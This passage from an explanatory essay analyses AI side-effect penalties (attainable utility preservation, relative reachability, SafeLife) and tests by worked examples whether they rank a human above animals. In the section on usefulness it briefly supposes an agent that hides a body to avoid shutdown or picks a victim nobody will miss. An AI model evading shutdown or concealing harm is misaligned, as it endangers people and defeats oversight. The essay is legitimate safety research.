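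More surprisingly, five random goals were enough to keep the agent from wedging the crate in the Options world. If the ability to pursue one goal were unrelated to the ability to pursue another, it would take an enormous number of random goals to find one that resembled "don't wedge the crate". The result supports the idea that damage affects the agent's ability to pursue many goals at once, at least in a world with dozens of states where the crate is one of very few things that can change. The penalty could also stop the agent from completing its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode and with it the pursuit of every auxiliary goal, so the agent earned 1 − λ for finishing, and it never finished when λ was above 1.

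### Rewarding the agent for future tasks

The formulas above define impact directly. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, started from a reason for caring about it, which is that people may want the agent to do something else in the same place later. If the robot breaks the vase, nobody can ask it to put flowers in the vase tomorrow. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for how well it could perform a future task that it doesn't yet know:

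extra reward(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach one particular state, and F(i) is its probability. Krakovna and colleagues made all tasks equally likely, though they mention one could learn F from human feedback. Vᵢ(s) is the average of γ raised to the number of steps the task would take, which is the same as reachability. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before that.

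In this form, the agent has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because future tasks involving sushi require that nobody has eaten it. Krakovna and colleagues remove that reason by adding an imaginary second agent that has done nothing since the start of the episode. Both agents try to reach the future task's goal, and the real agent gets its reward only once both have reached it. If the customer has eaten the sushi in the second agent's world, that agent can never reach the goal, so the real agent gains nothing by saving the sushi. In a deterministic environment, the reward for each task is the smaller of the two agents' values. This gives the agent the same incentives as RR, because rewarding what remains of a fixed total is equivalent to penalizing what has been lost.

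The second agent does nothing from the beginning, not just for one step, which avoids the flaw shown in the red-light example. For instance, an agent that has opened a door still has a reason to close it before the wind knocks over a vase inside.

The tests used the sushi world, a vase world, the box world, and a version of the puzzle game Sokoban in which the agent collects coins with two or three boxes in the way. The table shows the average number of times per episode that the agent took the sushi or caused a side effect.

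| Agent | Sushi taken | Vase | Box | Two boxes and coins | Three boxes and coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reward for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not feasible |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

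The exact method was perfect until it ran out of memory, which happened with just three boxes. The neural network that estimated the values could handle three boxes, but its agent still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent with no incentive to avoid them. The choice of β was cleaner than in the 2018 tests. Krakovna and colleagues used the largest β that still let the agent do its task (or, for the neural network, collect at least 90% of the reward). A designer can follow this rule without knowing which side effects are possible.

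### SafeLife

All of these worlds are small enough for an agent to visit every state. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) offers a much harder setting, based on John Conway's Game of Life. Each cell on a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes to life, and a living cell with fewer than two or more than three dies. These rules produce patterns that stay still, blink, travel or grow chaotically, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent walks around the grid, adding or removing living cells. It earns points for building patterns on blue squares or for removing red cells. There are also green patterns close to its work, which don't affect its reward.

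Wainwright and Eckersley score side effects by running a copy of the level without the agent and comparing the two outcomes. The score reflects how far the green cells in one outcome would have to move to match the other, plus a fixed penalty for each missing or extra cell. An agent that causes no side effects scores 0. Agents trained only on the task reward did the tasks competently but badly disrupted the green patterns.

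*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied AUP to SafeLife with a single auxiliary reward. Random rewards for individual states would not work there, because SafeLife has billions of states and the agent could never learn to pursue them. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps and collected pictures of its surroundings. A neural network then learned to compress each picture into one number from which it could roughly rebuild the picture, and that number became the auxiliary reward. Nobody labeled the pictures or chose what the number should represent. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward and the last 3.9 million learning the actual task with the AUP penalty, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

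Turner and colleagues compared this agent with one that used the same learning algorithm but had no penalty, on four kinds of levels.

| Levels | Reward compared with no penalty | Side effects compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, nothing else moving | higher | 27.8% |
| Build patterns, with yellow cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Build patterns, more green cells | lower | 63% |
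| Remove red cells | about equal | about 75% |

On the first two kinds of levels, AUP removed most of the damage and helped the agent do its task better. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning, but they did not establish why. AUP did less well on the other two kinds. The agent that removed red cells still did about three quarters of the damage. On levels with more green cells, AUP earned less reward and left 63% of the side effects.

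A crude penalty for every cell that differed from its initial state did better than AUP on side effects in both of the harder cases, though the agent earned less reward. This is not very surprising, because on levels where nothing moves by itself, counting changed cells is nearly the same as the researchers' own side-effect score. When yellow cells appeared at random, the crude penalty usually kept the agent from earning any reward.

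Other findings make it harder to say how well the method would work elsewhere. The agents were tested on the same levels they had trained on, in sets of eight, and the results varied noticeably between sets. In separate runs on the easiest levels, the standard settings left just over half of the side effects, rather than 27.8%. The method still reduced side effects when every episode took place in a new level. Using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one made the results worse, the opposite of what happened in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues could not explain this, but they suspected that destroying patterns lowers the attainable value of so many goals that almost any one of them is enough to detect the damage. With large values of λ, the agent stopped moving.

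### What the scores measured

SafeLife's score counts disturbed green cells and weights them equally. This suits its purpose of testing whether an agent can learn to be careful without any hint about what to be careful with. Wainwright and Eckersley consider it cheating to train an agent with a penalty that treats cell colors differently. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020), another study that used SafeLife, describes the underlying difficulty that a side-effect measure suited to many different settings is hard to define.

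The gridworld scores don't distinguish between kinds of harm either. Turner and colleagues gave each agent 1 point for finishing its task and subtracted 2 for the side effect, whatever it was. An agent that bumps into the person in the Damage world removes that person from the grid and loses 2 points, the same as for pushing a crate into a corner. The scoring didn't need to be finer, because no world contained both a person in danger and a crate that the agent might wedge. An AUP agent avoids the person because the collision would change what the agent itself could still achieve on its random goals. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the general point that both AUP and the future-task method protect the agent's own options.

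None of these experiments made an agent choose between harming two things that people value differently. The Box world comes close to a choice between harms, but both harms are to the same box. The boxes in the coin puzzles are all alike.

SafeLife's navigation levels come closer still to making an agent weigh one harm against another. The agent's only task is to find the exit, and it may have to cross either a fragile green pattern or a chaotic yellow one. Wainwright and Eckersley want it to cross the yellow pattern, which grows back after a disturbance, while the green one doesn't. An agent could in principle make that choice from reachability alone. But reachability ranks harms by whether the damage can be undone, and people often care more about other things. A broken leg heals and a broken drinking glass doesn't, but a robot that has to hit one should still hit the glass. Turner and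 colleagues left the navigation levels for future work. When Wainwright and Eckersley tried their own simple penalty on these levels, even mild versions nearly stopped the agent from finding the exit and didn't improve safety.

### Uses of the formulas in 2025 and 2026

The agents in these experiments were lookup tables and small neural networks. Many of today's agents are language models that operate software. To study unrequested changes by these agents, researchers have mostly tested finished systems, according to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026). For example, they check whether a model recognizes a risky course of action or goes along with a harmful request. These tests don't measure the effect of training with a penalty on lost options.

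Option-loss penalties have since been used as components of other designs. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) describes an agent that estimates Q-values for imagined situations and incurs a penalty when an action lowers them compared with doing nothing at that step. This penalty combines AUP's stepwise baseline with RR's practice of counting only losses. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses an AUP-style term in proofs about agents that let people correct them or switch them off. The term's possible auxiliary goals include keeping the off-switch within people's reach. In his exchange with Holtman, Turner had considered this use the most important, and it doesn't require the agent to rank anyone's injuries.

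Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of AUP's penalty but replace its Q-values with scores from a group of overseers. They object that AUP requires Q-values for every auxiliary goal and gives the designer no principled way to choose λ. In their method, the overseers score each action the agent proposes, and the penalty is the total difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious default action. An overseer can be a smaller language model, a hand-written safety check or anything else that outputs a number. The method raises λ after a harmful outcome and lowers it after a harmless one, so that the rate of harm approaches a limit the user chooses.

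Overman and Bayati tested this on programming tasks with a deliberately misaligned agent, and on games that record ethical violations. In both, the rate of violations came close to the limit they had set. But an overseer's score can reflect any amount of knowledge about what people object to, so good results with such scores are not evidence of what an agent can achieve by counting options alone.

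## Whether lost options rank a person above a cat or a pigeon

The calculations below test Krakovna's claim that hitting a pedestrian eliminates more options than making a pigeon fly. They are illustrative, use invented figures, and are small enough to check by hand. They do not come from Krakovna, Turner or Holtman.

In Krakovna's example, suppose the pedestrian and the pigeon can each be on the road, somewhere else, or dead, and the agent can bring about any of these conditions as long as the person or bird is alive and within reach. If the car kills the pedestrian, only one of the three conditions remains reachable, and undiscounted relative reachability (RR) gives a penalty of 2/3. If the pigeon flies off and comes back later, all three of its conditions remain reachable and the penalty is 0, so Krakovna is right about this case. But if the pigeon flies off for good, the agent can no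 longer put it back on the road or kill it, and the penalty is again 2/3. RR separates changes the agent can reverse from changes it can't, so it can penalize a harmless departure as much as a death.

In Holtman's version every victim dies, so this difference is no longer available.

### One bit for each individual

The simplest description of the world records only whether each individual is alive. The agent can kill any of them but can't revive them, so undiscounted RR treats them like the vases in Krakovna's room. The first death halves the number of reachable states, which gives a penalty of 1/2 whether the victim is a human, a cat or a pigeon. Killing two pigeons gives a penalty of 3/4, which is more than for killing one human, and killing ten gives 1,023/1,024.

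Discounting doesn't rank one species above another either. Krakovna and colleagues calculate that the discounted penalty for breaking one of two vases is (1 + γ)/4 for either vase, or 0.475 with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The calculation would be the same if the vases were a person and a pigeon.

The order of the deaths does affect the penalty, because with the stepwise baseline the agent is penalized only for what its latest action removes. After a car has killed ten pigeons, 1/1,024 of the states are left. Killing a person then removes half of those, for a penalty of 1/2,048. If the car had hit the person first, the penalty for that death would have been 1/2.

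### More conditions for a person

Using one bit to record whether each individual is alive or dead is arguably unfair to Krakovna's measure, because an agent can do many more things with a living person than with a living pigeon. Suppose instead that ten yes-or-no facts describe a living human, such as whether they are indoors or have had lunch, and that the agent can change each of them. A living human then has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible conditions. A living cat has five such facts and 32 conditions, and a living pigeon has three facts and 8 conditions. Each individual also has one dead condition, which is irreversible.

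Killing the human leaves one of the human's 1,025 conditions, so the penalty is 1,024/1,025. Killing a pigeon leaves one of its nine conditions, so the penalty is 8/9. For several victims, the remaining shares are multiplied together.

| Victims | Share of reachable states left | Penalty (d) |
|---|---|---|
| One pigeon | 1/9 | 0.88889 |
| One cat | 1/33 | 0.96970 |
| Two pigeons | 1/81 | 0.98765 |
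| Three pigeons | 1/729 | 0.99863 |
| One human | 1/1,025 | 0.99902 |
| Two cats | 1/1,089 | 0.99908 |
| Four pigeons | 1/6,561 | 0.99985 |

The ranking of single victims now matches what most people would want, with the human first, then the cat, then the pigeon. But humans still get far too little weight relative to animals, since two cats or four pigeons count for more than one human.

These rates depend on how many facts the designer records about each creature. One human counts for log 1,025 / log 9, or about 3.2, pigeons, which is close to the ratio of ten facts to three. To make one human outweigh 1,000 pigeons, the designer would have to record about 3,170 facts about the human while keeping the pigeon at three. No finite description gives people the absolute priority over animals that the German ethics commission asked for, because killing enough pigeons always leaves a smaller share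 of states reachable than killing one human does.

The designer can also overturn the ranking by accident. Suppose an ornithologist adds nine more facts about the pigeon, such as which way it faces and whether it wears a ring on its left leg. The living pigeon can then be in 4,096 conditions, and its death scores 4,096/4,097, or 0.99976. One pigeon now outranks the human, though nothing about the pigeon or anyone's concern for it has changed.

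Even a correct ranking may have little effect on what the agent does. In the table, the unscaled penalty for the human's death is only 0.0004 higher than for the deaths of three pigeons. With the scale β at 10, the agent would give up only 0.004 points of task reward to kill the pigeons instead of the human. For it to give up a whole point, β would have to be about 2,500, and the penalty for killing a single pigeon would then be about 2,200 points. The unscaled penalty can't exceed 1, so all serious harms get penalties just below 1.

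Krakovna and colleagues also sketch a variant for worlds with too many states to visit, which can distinguish a human from a pigeon. A state that the agent can no longer reach still counts in part if the agent can reach a similar one. The partial credit is e^(−δ), where δ is the distance between the two states. Suppose again that each individual is one bit, and that a human's death puts two otherwise identical states 3 units apart, while a pigeon's puts them 0.1 units apart. If distances add up, the penalty is 0.475 for the human's death and 0.048 for a pigeon's, and it takes 14 dead pigeons to outrank the human. This is a clear improvement, but it comes entirely from the two distances, which somebody had to choose and which act as value weights. The limit also remains, since 15 dead pigeons would outrank the human even if the human's distance were infinite.

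### Counting goals instead of states

Under attainable utility preservation (AUP), whether a person ranks above a cat or a pigeon depends on which auxiliary goals the designer supplies. Suppose each goal assigns every individual a random weight between −1 and 1, and its value is the sum of the weights of those alive at the end. An agent pursuing such a goal would keep alive everyone with a positive weight and kill everyone with a negative one, so a living individual contributes their weight if it is positive and nothing otherwise. Half of the weights are positive, and those average 1/2, so each living individual adds 1/4 on average to the value the agent can attain. A dead individual adds nothing, so each death lowers that value by 1/4 on average, whether the individual is a person, a cat or a pigeon.

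Unlike the RR penalty, this penalty grows by the same amount with each pigeon's death, so ten deaths add 2.5. It can therefore express any exchange rate. If the designer draws the human's weight from −1,000 to 1,000, the human's death adds 250, as much as the deaths of 1,000 pigeons. But by choosing that range, the designer has already specified how much a human matters.

The gridworld experiments with AUP gave each state its own random reward. A simplified version assigns an independent random value between 0 and 1 to every final state and lets the agent choose the best one it can reach. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses the fact that the best of one such draw is worth 1/2 on average and the best of two is worth 2/3. For n draws, the average is n/(n + 1). If a world has one human and nine pigeons, each represented by one bit for alive or dead,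 there are 1,024 final states and the best is worth 1,024/1,025 on average. After any single death, human or pigeon, 512 remain and the best is worth 512/513, a loss of about 0.001.

The agent has so many final states to choose from that it will nearly always find an excellent one among the remaining half. The penalty becomes large only when very few options are left. If the agent kills all nine pigeons, two final states remain, the best is worth 2/3, and the loss is 0.332.

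| Penalty | One human | One pigeon | Nine pigeons | Nine pigeons relative to one human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR, one bit each | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.998 | 2 times |
| AUP, random weight for each individual | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 9 times |
| AUP, random value for each final state | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.332 | 341 times |

The world and the deaths are the same in all three rows. Multiplying a penalty by a constant would change the first three columns of figures but not the last. All three penalties are larger for the deaths of nine pigeons than for the death of one human. The ratio between the two, which has nothing to do with people or pigeons, varies by a factor of more than 100 across the penalties.

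### The symmetry argument

There is a general reason why a human and a pigeon kept getting the same number. Krakovna and colleagues show that RR and AUP share one form, which they call a value-difference measure:

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ · f(Vₓ(s′) − Vₓ(s))

Here s is the actual state and s′ is the baseline. For RR, each x is a state and Vₓ is its reachability. For AUP, each x is an auxiliary goal and Vₓ is the attainable value for that goal. The function f determines whether gains count, and the weights wₓ are normally equal.

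Suppose two individuals, A and B, could trade places without changing the dynamics, the agent's access to them, or the distribution of auxiliary goals. Whatever can happen to A can then happen to B with the same consequences, the agent is equally able to help or harm either one, and the auxiliary goals are as likely to favor A in any given way as to favor B in that way. Killing A and killing B must therefore receive the same penalty.

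This is because every auxiliary goal has a twin in which A and B have traded places. The agent can achieve exactly as much on the first goal after A's death as on the twin after B's death. If it does nothing, it can achieve the same amount on both. So A's death changes the value of the first goal by the same amount as B's death changes the value of the twin. Each goal is as likely as its twin, so the average change over all goals is the same for both deaths. The same argument works for RR with states in place of goals, where every state has a twin with the same weight.

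This reasoning relies on a standard fact about decision problems. If a rearrangement of states and actions leaves the dynamics and rewards unchanged, matching choices have the same optimal value, as *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (2020) explains. *Learning Symmetric Embeddings for Equivariant World Models* (2022) credits Zinkevich and Balch (2001) with showing that the value function doesn't change under such a symmetry. The argument about A and B applies this fact to pairs of goals, so no single goal has to treat A and B alike.

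A human's death and a pigeon's are guaranteed to count equally only on average. If a designer draws 30 random goals that weight individuals, the human's death will, by chance, count for less than a given pigeon's in about half of such sets.

Even if the agent's software has separate, accurate categories for humans and pigeons, the penalties will be equal as long as the three conditions hold. To get different penalties, the designer has to change the goals or their weights, or the world has to work differently for the two. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) concludes that an agent that will learn its true objective only later should stay able to complete a wide range of plausible objectives. Plausible objectives presumably involve living people more often than living pigeons, but a designer who restricts the goals to plausible ones is already using knowledge of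 what people want.

A theorem in Turner and colleagues' paper on power seems at first to support Krakovna's claim without requiring any such knowledge. They define an agent's power in a state as roughly the average value it could attain from there across a distribution of goals, and they compare states by their options. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which restates the argument, counts a state as having more options if the agent can reach a larger set of visit distributions from it, which describe how often the agent would visit each state. If the options in one state include a copy of those in another, the first state gives the agent at least as much power for most goal distributions. "Most" means that, for any distribution, if we shuffle which states get which rewards in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favor the first state as favor the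 second.

With 1,024 conditions for the human and 8 for the pigeon, the theorem supports Krakovna's ranking. A world with a living human and a dead pigeon contains a copy of the options in a world with a living pigeon and a dead human. But the theorem gives only an order, so it can't be used to answer Holtman's question about how many pigeons equal one person. The ranking depends on the same descriptions as the table above, and the ornithologist's extra facts would reverse it. The theorem also counts every shuffled version equally, although Turner and colleagues point out that some may be more likely in practice.

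They also warn that their result compares states only in pairs, which matters when ranking three kinds of victim. Suppose 60% of the shuffled goals put the human above the cat and 60% put the cat above the pigeon. As few as 20% of the goals may do both, and so give the complete order of human, cat and pigeon.

### Usefulness to the agent

The best reply to the symmetry argument is that its conditions don't hold in the real world. People repair machines, unlock doors, answer questions and sell things, while pigeons do none of this. A person's death should therefore make many goals harder for an agent to achieve, including goals that don't refer to people, and the penalty would reflect that without any instruction about human worth.

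Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to a factory. They list harming workers and breaking expensive equipment as mistakes that affect the agent's ability to pursue a wide range of goals. They also suggest using auxiliary goals from an agent's earlier training. An agent that has learned to handle vases, clean and make widgets would then be penalized for anything that interferes with those tasks, in proportion to the interference. Injuring a worker who keeps the widget machine running would therefore bring a large penalty.

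So usefulness gives people some protection, and on an ordinary street the average person probably affects more of a robot's goals than the average pigeon does. Looking at particular victims makes it easier to judge whether that protection is right. Suppose a farm robot has 100 auxiliary goals worth up to 1 point each, and a goal loses half its value when someone the robot relies on dies. The robot has never met any of the victims.

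| Victim | Goals affected | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger who maintains the charging stations | 40 | 20 |
| A sheepdog at work | 10 | 5 |
| A hermit who deals with nobody | 0 | 0 |
| A family's old cat | 0 | 0 |

The penalty protects the stranger well and puts them above the dog. It also puts the dog above the hermit, which most adults in the surveys on humans and animals would reject. Different figures wouldn't help, because the robot has a use for the dog but not for the hermit. Adding goals that assign random weights to the individuals themselves wouldn't help either, because these goals raise all four penalties by the same amount on average. The penalty also ranks people by how useful they are to a machine. A frail or disabled person may well rank lower than a healthy one, although the German rules prohibit distinctions by physical or mental constitution.

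The robot's goals include the cat's value to the family only if the family reacts. If the family bars the robot from the house afterwards and 6 goals lose half their value, the penalty rises to 3, and the pet now outranks the hermit too. The penalty for a stray cat that nobody knows stays at 0.

Other people's reactions might also protect the hermit. Police investigate killings, and an agent that expects them to switch it off would lose almost all of its 100 points. This is probably the strongest protection that usefulness can offer, and it may be considerable in a well-policed city. It works because the police already care more about people than about pigeons, so their values enter the penalty through the agent's predictions. It fails when the agent expects nobody to find out. AUP would add a penalty for hiding the body, because escaping shutdown is a large change, but it wouldn't add one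 for choosing a victim whom nobody will miss.

Usefulness also makes people replaceable. Turner and colleagues prove a limit on how much a reversible change can matter. If the agent can get from one state to another and back, taking at most k steps each way, then for rewards between 0 and 1 no goal's value can change by more than

(1 − γᵏ) / (1 − γ)

Suppose the farm's state description records only whether an electrician is on duty. The robot kills the electrician but can bring in another within ten steps. With γ at 0.996, the penalty for each goal is at most 9.8 points out of a possible 250, so the death counts as a short interruption of service. If the description named each electrician, the change would be irreversible. The penalty for a killing therefore again depends on what the designer chose to record.

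A guard who keeps the robot out of a warehouse is an obstacle to many goals, so the guard's death would increase the robot's ability to achieve them. AUP penalizes that increase, which discourages the killing, but the size of the penalty still depends on how much the guard was in the way.

Usefulness also depends on an agent's surroundings. In a comment on the forum post *Value Impact*, which imagines creatures that hoard pebbles, a reader objected that cash isn't useful to every agent, since it would be worthless to the creatures if they traded only in pebbles. The usefulness of living things varies in the same way, so a robot that sends its messages by carrier pigeon would have good reason to spare a pigeon before a hermit.

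### The vase on the other side of the planet

Discounting is part of the reason why Turner's distant vase would never show up in AUP's calculation. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives the agent 1 point for every step on which it can see a whole vase, and it needs N steps to get the vase into view. The most it can collect is

γᴺ / (1 − γ)

If the vase breaks, the agent loses this amount. The table shows the loss for γ = 0.97, which Turner and colleagues used in SafeLife, and for γ = 0.996, which they used in the gridworlds.

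| Steps until the vase is in view | Loss with γ = 0.97 | Loss with γ = 0.996 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 | 250 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 167 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000000002 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | less than 10⁻¹³⁰ | about 10⁻¹⁵ |

The other side of the planet is about 20,000 kilometers away, or 20 million one-meter steps. At that distance the loss is practically zero. γ would have to be about 0.999999965 for the goal to keep even half its value.

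The formula treats a person at that distance no better than the vase, even when a goal rewards that particular person's company. An agent that reroutes a truck by computer could cause a death on another continent and receive a smaller penalty than it would for chipping a cup on its own desk.

Discounting shrinks the loss of a distant vase only because the agent has to travel to benefit from it. A goal that rewards the vase being whole, wherever the agent is, would lose its value as soon as the vase broke, however far away it was. Exact RR would also register the loss, since every state with a whole vase would become unreachable. But both require a description of the world that includes the distant vase, and one that included every vase on Earth would be enormous. Krakovna and colleagues say that exact RR isn't tractable beyond gridworlds, because it needs the reachability between all pairs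 of states. They suggest using a set of representative states, which would leave out most of the world's vases.

In SafeLife, the agent saw a window of 25 by 25 cells centered on itself, and its auxiliary reward came from pictures of its surroundings. A green pattern more than 12 cells away horizontally or vertically therefore had no effect on that reward until the agent moved closer. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect, and leave the problem to future work.

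Raising γ would bring distant things back into the calculation, but it makes the agent harder to train. In the gridworld where the agent must not wedge a crate in a corner, Turner and colleagues got the best results with γ at about 0.996. With γ closer to 1, the agent performed worse because it needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values. With a lower γ, the auxiliary values depended so much on the agent's immediate surroundings that just moving incurred a substantial penalty.

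## The argument that a penalty must draw on human preferences

The penalty doesn't cover a vase on the other side of the planet because the agent can't easily reach it. In 2019, a year before the exchange about pedestrians and pigeons, Stuart Armstrong described a different problem, involving an object directly in a robot's path. He had tried several times to define low impact and failed, and mainly for that reason he had come to think that no formula would work without some information about what people want.

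### The bucket of water

Armstrong's robot has to reach a destination, and the fastest way is to run through a shallow pool. A bucket of water stands at the front of the pool, and the robot will kick it in on the way. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. Armstrong asked whether the kick is reversible.

Armstrong gave three examples in which a robot does the same thing to a bucket of water, but the difficulty of undoing it depends on what people want back. If the bucket held ordinary water, people only want a bucketful, and the robot can dip the bucket back into the pool. If somebody had carefully balanced the water for an industrial process, they want the same balance of salts, which takes a lot of difficult work to restore. If the water came from the last bath a widow's adored husband took before he died, she wants the very same molecules, which nobody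 can restore.

A robot that always walked around the buckets would spare all three, but Armstrong rejected this as a general rule. Almost every action is irreversible in some way. Crossing a room moves dust and air, and there is always a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how good they are) under which that change is a disaster. A robot that avoids everything some utility function would count as a disaster can't do anything. So it has to be willing to kick a bucket when nobody cares about the contents and kicking it is worthwhile, and both conditions are judgments about human values.

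Armstrong made the same point with an imaginary AI that has only four outputs. Three of them turn on a green, a red or a blue light. The fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, and the developers can't remember which. A utility function could give 100 points if no yellow light comes on in the room during the next hour, and an astronomically negative score if one does. Under that function, starting the war has less impact than turning on the yellow light. He argued that somebody has to rule out such a function, even though nobody would choose it.

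This objection works against a rule that considers the worst case over all utility functions, but AUP adds up changes across many goals. If each goal's rewards lie between 0 and 1, a single goal about yellow lights contributes little to the total, while a nuclear war would ruin the agent's prospects for most of the other goals. AUP can therefore distinguish a war from a lamp without anyone ruling out the strange goal. It has more trouble with the bucket. Replacing the widow's water with ordinary water leaves the agent's own options unchanged, so by the symmetry argument the two kicks get the same penalty.

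### Turner's and Krakovna's replies

Alexander Turner thought Armstrong had framed the problem wrongly. He agreed that it is very hard to infer from observing the world what minimal impact on people would be, but said AUP doesn't try to do this. He expected a reasonably farsighted robot to walk around the bucket, since kicking it would change how well the robot could pursue most goals, and he saw no real risk in leaving it alone. He also didn't think the designer has to worry about molecules, because an agent that perceives the world through sensors gets auxiliary goals about what those sensors report.

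That removes the molecules, but it may remove the salts too. A robot that can't detect the salts has no auxiliary goal that depends directly on them, so it may treat the industrial water like any other water. Another participant in the discussion observed that choosing what a system tracks already means choosing some of its preferences, because nobody can then tell it to care about anything else. Armstrong answered that this was his argument.

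Victoria Krakovna considered the discussion of molecules and reversibility a distraction from Armstrong's main objection, which she put to Turner as a dilemma. If designers use information about human preferences to choose AUP's auxiliary goals, Turner and Armstrong agree. If they don't, AUP may give the same penalty for kicking a bucket that somebody treasures as for kicking one that nobody wants. Turner could reply that AUP works under any description of the world that can express what people care about, but this helps only a designer who knows which descriptions those are. A description that records only the amount of water can't express the widow's loss, and a designer with no information about preferences can't know that something is missing.

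Armstrong then added that the robot sometimes must kick the bucket. Krakovna suggested that the scale of the penalty could represent how much the contents matter compared with the robot's task, and that value weights could represent how much they matter compared with other things. Suppose that kicking any of the three buckets has an unweighted impact of 0.2 and that the scale is 10. The robot loses 1 point by walking around a bucket on an ordinary errand, and 50 points when it is on its way to rescue somebody. The weights below are invented.

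| Contents of the bucket | Weight | Penalty for kicking it | On an errand | During a rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary water | 0.1 | 0.2 | kicks it | kicks it |
| Industrial water | 1 | 2 | walks around | kicks it |
| The husband's bath water | 5 | 10 | walks around | kicks it |

Without the weights, the penalty is 2 points for every bucket. The robot then makes only one mistake, an unnecessary detour around the ordinary water, which fits Turner's remark that leaving the bucket alone is harmless. But this depends on the scale of the penalty. With a scale of 4 instead of 10, the unweighted penalty is 0.8, and the robot kicks the widow's bucket to save a little time on an errand. Unweighted penalties also add up. If the fast route to the rescue disturbs 30 such things that nobody cares about, the penalties total 60 points and the robot takes the slow route. With a weight of 0.1 for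 each, they total only 6.

### Replacement cost and later consequences

Two other participants tried to tell the buckets apart without asking what anyone wants. One argued that most utility functions don't depend on a particular collection of atoms, so a refilled bucket with the same salts is about as good as the original. On this view, kicking over the original reduces the attainable value of a goal by roughly the cost of recreating the contents. The penalty is larger for an expensive mixture than for a cheap one, and smaller for a mixture with few uses because fewer goals depend on it. The participant was very unsure whether AUP behaves this way.

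If it does, the penalty works well for the industrial water, provided that the robot can detect the salts. It is far too small for the bath water. Used bath water costs almost nothing to replace for anyone who doesn't mind whose bath it came from, and hardly any goals involve it, but the widow can never replace what she lost. A family's old cat raises much the same problem, since another cat may be free from a shelter.

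The other proposal looked at later consequences. In it, the robot has an hour to act and another hour to undo what it did. The test then compares the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, using only quantities that help to predict the future, such as the energy in a system or the positions of its large objects. If slightly different water would make a nuclear reactor explode, the robot mustn't tip out the bucket that supplies the reactor, but it may tip out one that somebody was about to empty into a swimming pool. It may also move around even though it might start a storm by chance, because it is just as likely to prevent one. But it may not twitch its elbow in exactly the way that it knows will cause a hurricane.

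Armstrong was not persuaded, because what people accept as "the same" varies so much with their purpose. Someone who needs any liquid will be happy with purple-tinted alcohol, but the widow will accept no substitute. A measure based on energy or predictability can't account for these differences. It does flag the reactor, so it separates some catastrophes from trifles. But in Holtman's example, every choice ends in a small physical event on a road, and the choices differ in how much the victims matter.

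Somebody else pointed out that people have an easier way to deal with unfamiliar buckets. They assume that nobody would leave something precious unattended in a cheap-looking container that is in everyone's way. A robot could make the same guess, but only if it knew how people treat the things they value.

Krakovna wrote in the same thread that impact measures don't have to be value-agnostic, as long as they need less information about preferences than learning human values in general would. Armstrong replied that he fully agreed.

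### Shah's three requirements

Rohin Shah had already raised a more general doubt. He wanted an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), safe (able to prevent every catastrophe) and useful (the AI can still do things people want), but he thought it was hard to meet all three requirements at once. In his view, researchers were clearly aiming for objectivity and safety and had little to say about usefulness.

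A penalty can easily be both objective and safe if the agent doesn't have to be useful. Suppose the agent can earn at most 1 point from its task and gets 0 for doing nothing. If the penalty is 2 for everything except doing nothing, the agent will never act. Shah pointed out that this penalty satisfied nearly every condition on Turner's list for good impact measures. The exception was the condition that the measure correspond to a natural concept, and Shah found a constant penalty at least as natural as AUP's practice of penalizing gains in ability along with losses.

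To show why values matter, he used AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's best players of the board game Go. If people had valued human superiority at games above almost everything else, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe, even though its physical effects would have been tiny. An objective measure ignores that difference in values, so it must either permit AlphaGo and fail to prevent a catastrophe in the imagined world, or forbid it and rule out a harmless and interesting program in ours.

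Turner answered that a low-impact agent could beat people at Go, but they could still win later, for instance by switching it off. He didn't think human goals are such that a single defeat ruins everything forever, though one could stipulate a goal like that. Real catastrophes, unlike more benign events, destroy people's ability to achieve many different goals. If people can recover from the bad things an agent does, the impact measure has worked. Shah accepted that his example was a bit extreme and that it was probably fine to assume people have no such goals.

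Another participant suggested that the goal of never causing extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation, might have this form after all. Turner conceded that AUP does nothing about suffering inside an AI's own computations. But he doubted that people hold the goal so absolutely, because a single past instance would then already have partly ruined the universe for them. He thought people want as little suffering as possible, and that an impact measure can leave some of the work of preventing it to other methods.

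Turner's standard of recovery weakens Shah's argument about catastrophes, but it doesn't help with Holtman's example. Humanity can recover from the death of any one pigeon, cat or person, so a measure that only has to keep humanity's prospects intact may permit any of the three deaths. Getting the car to choose the right victim requires more than safety in Turner's sense, and that choice depends directly on values.

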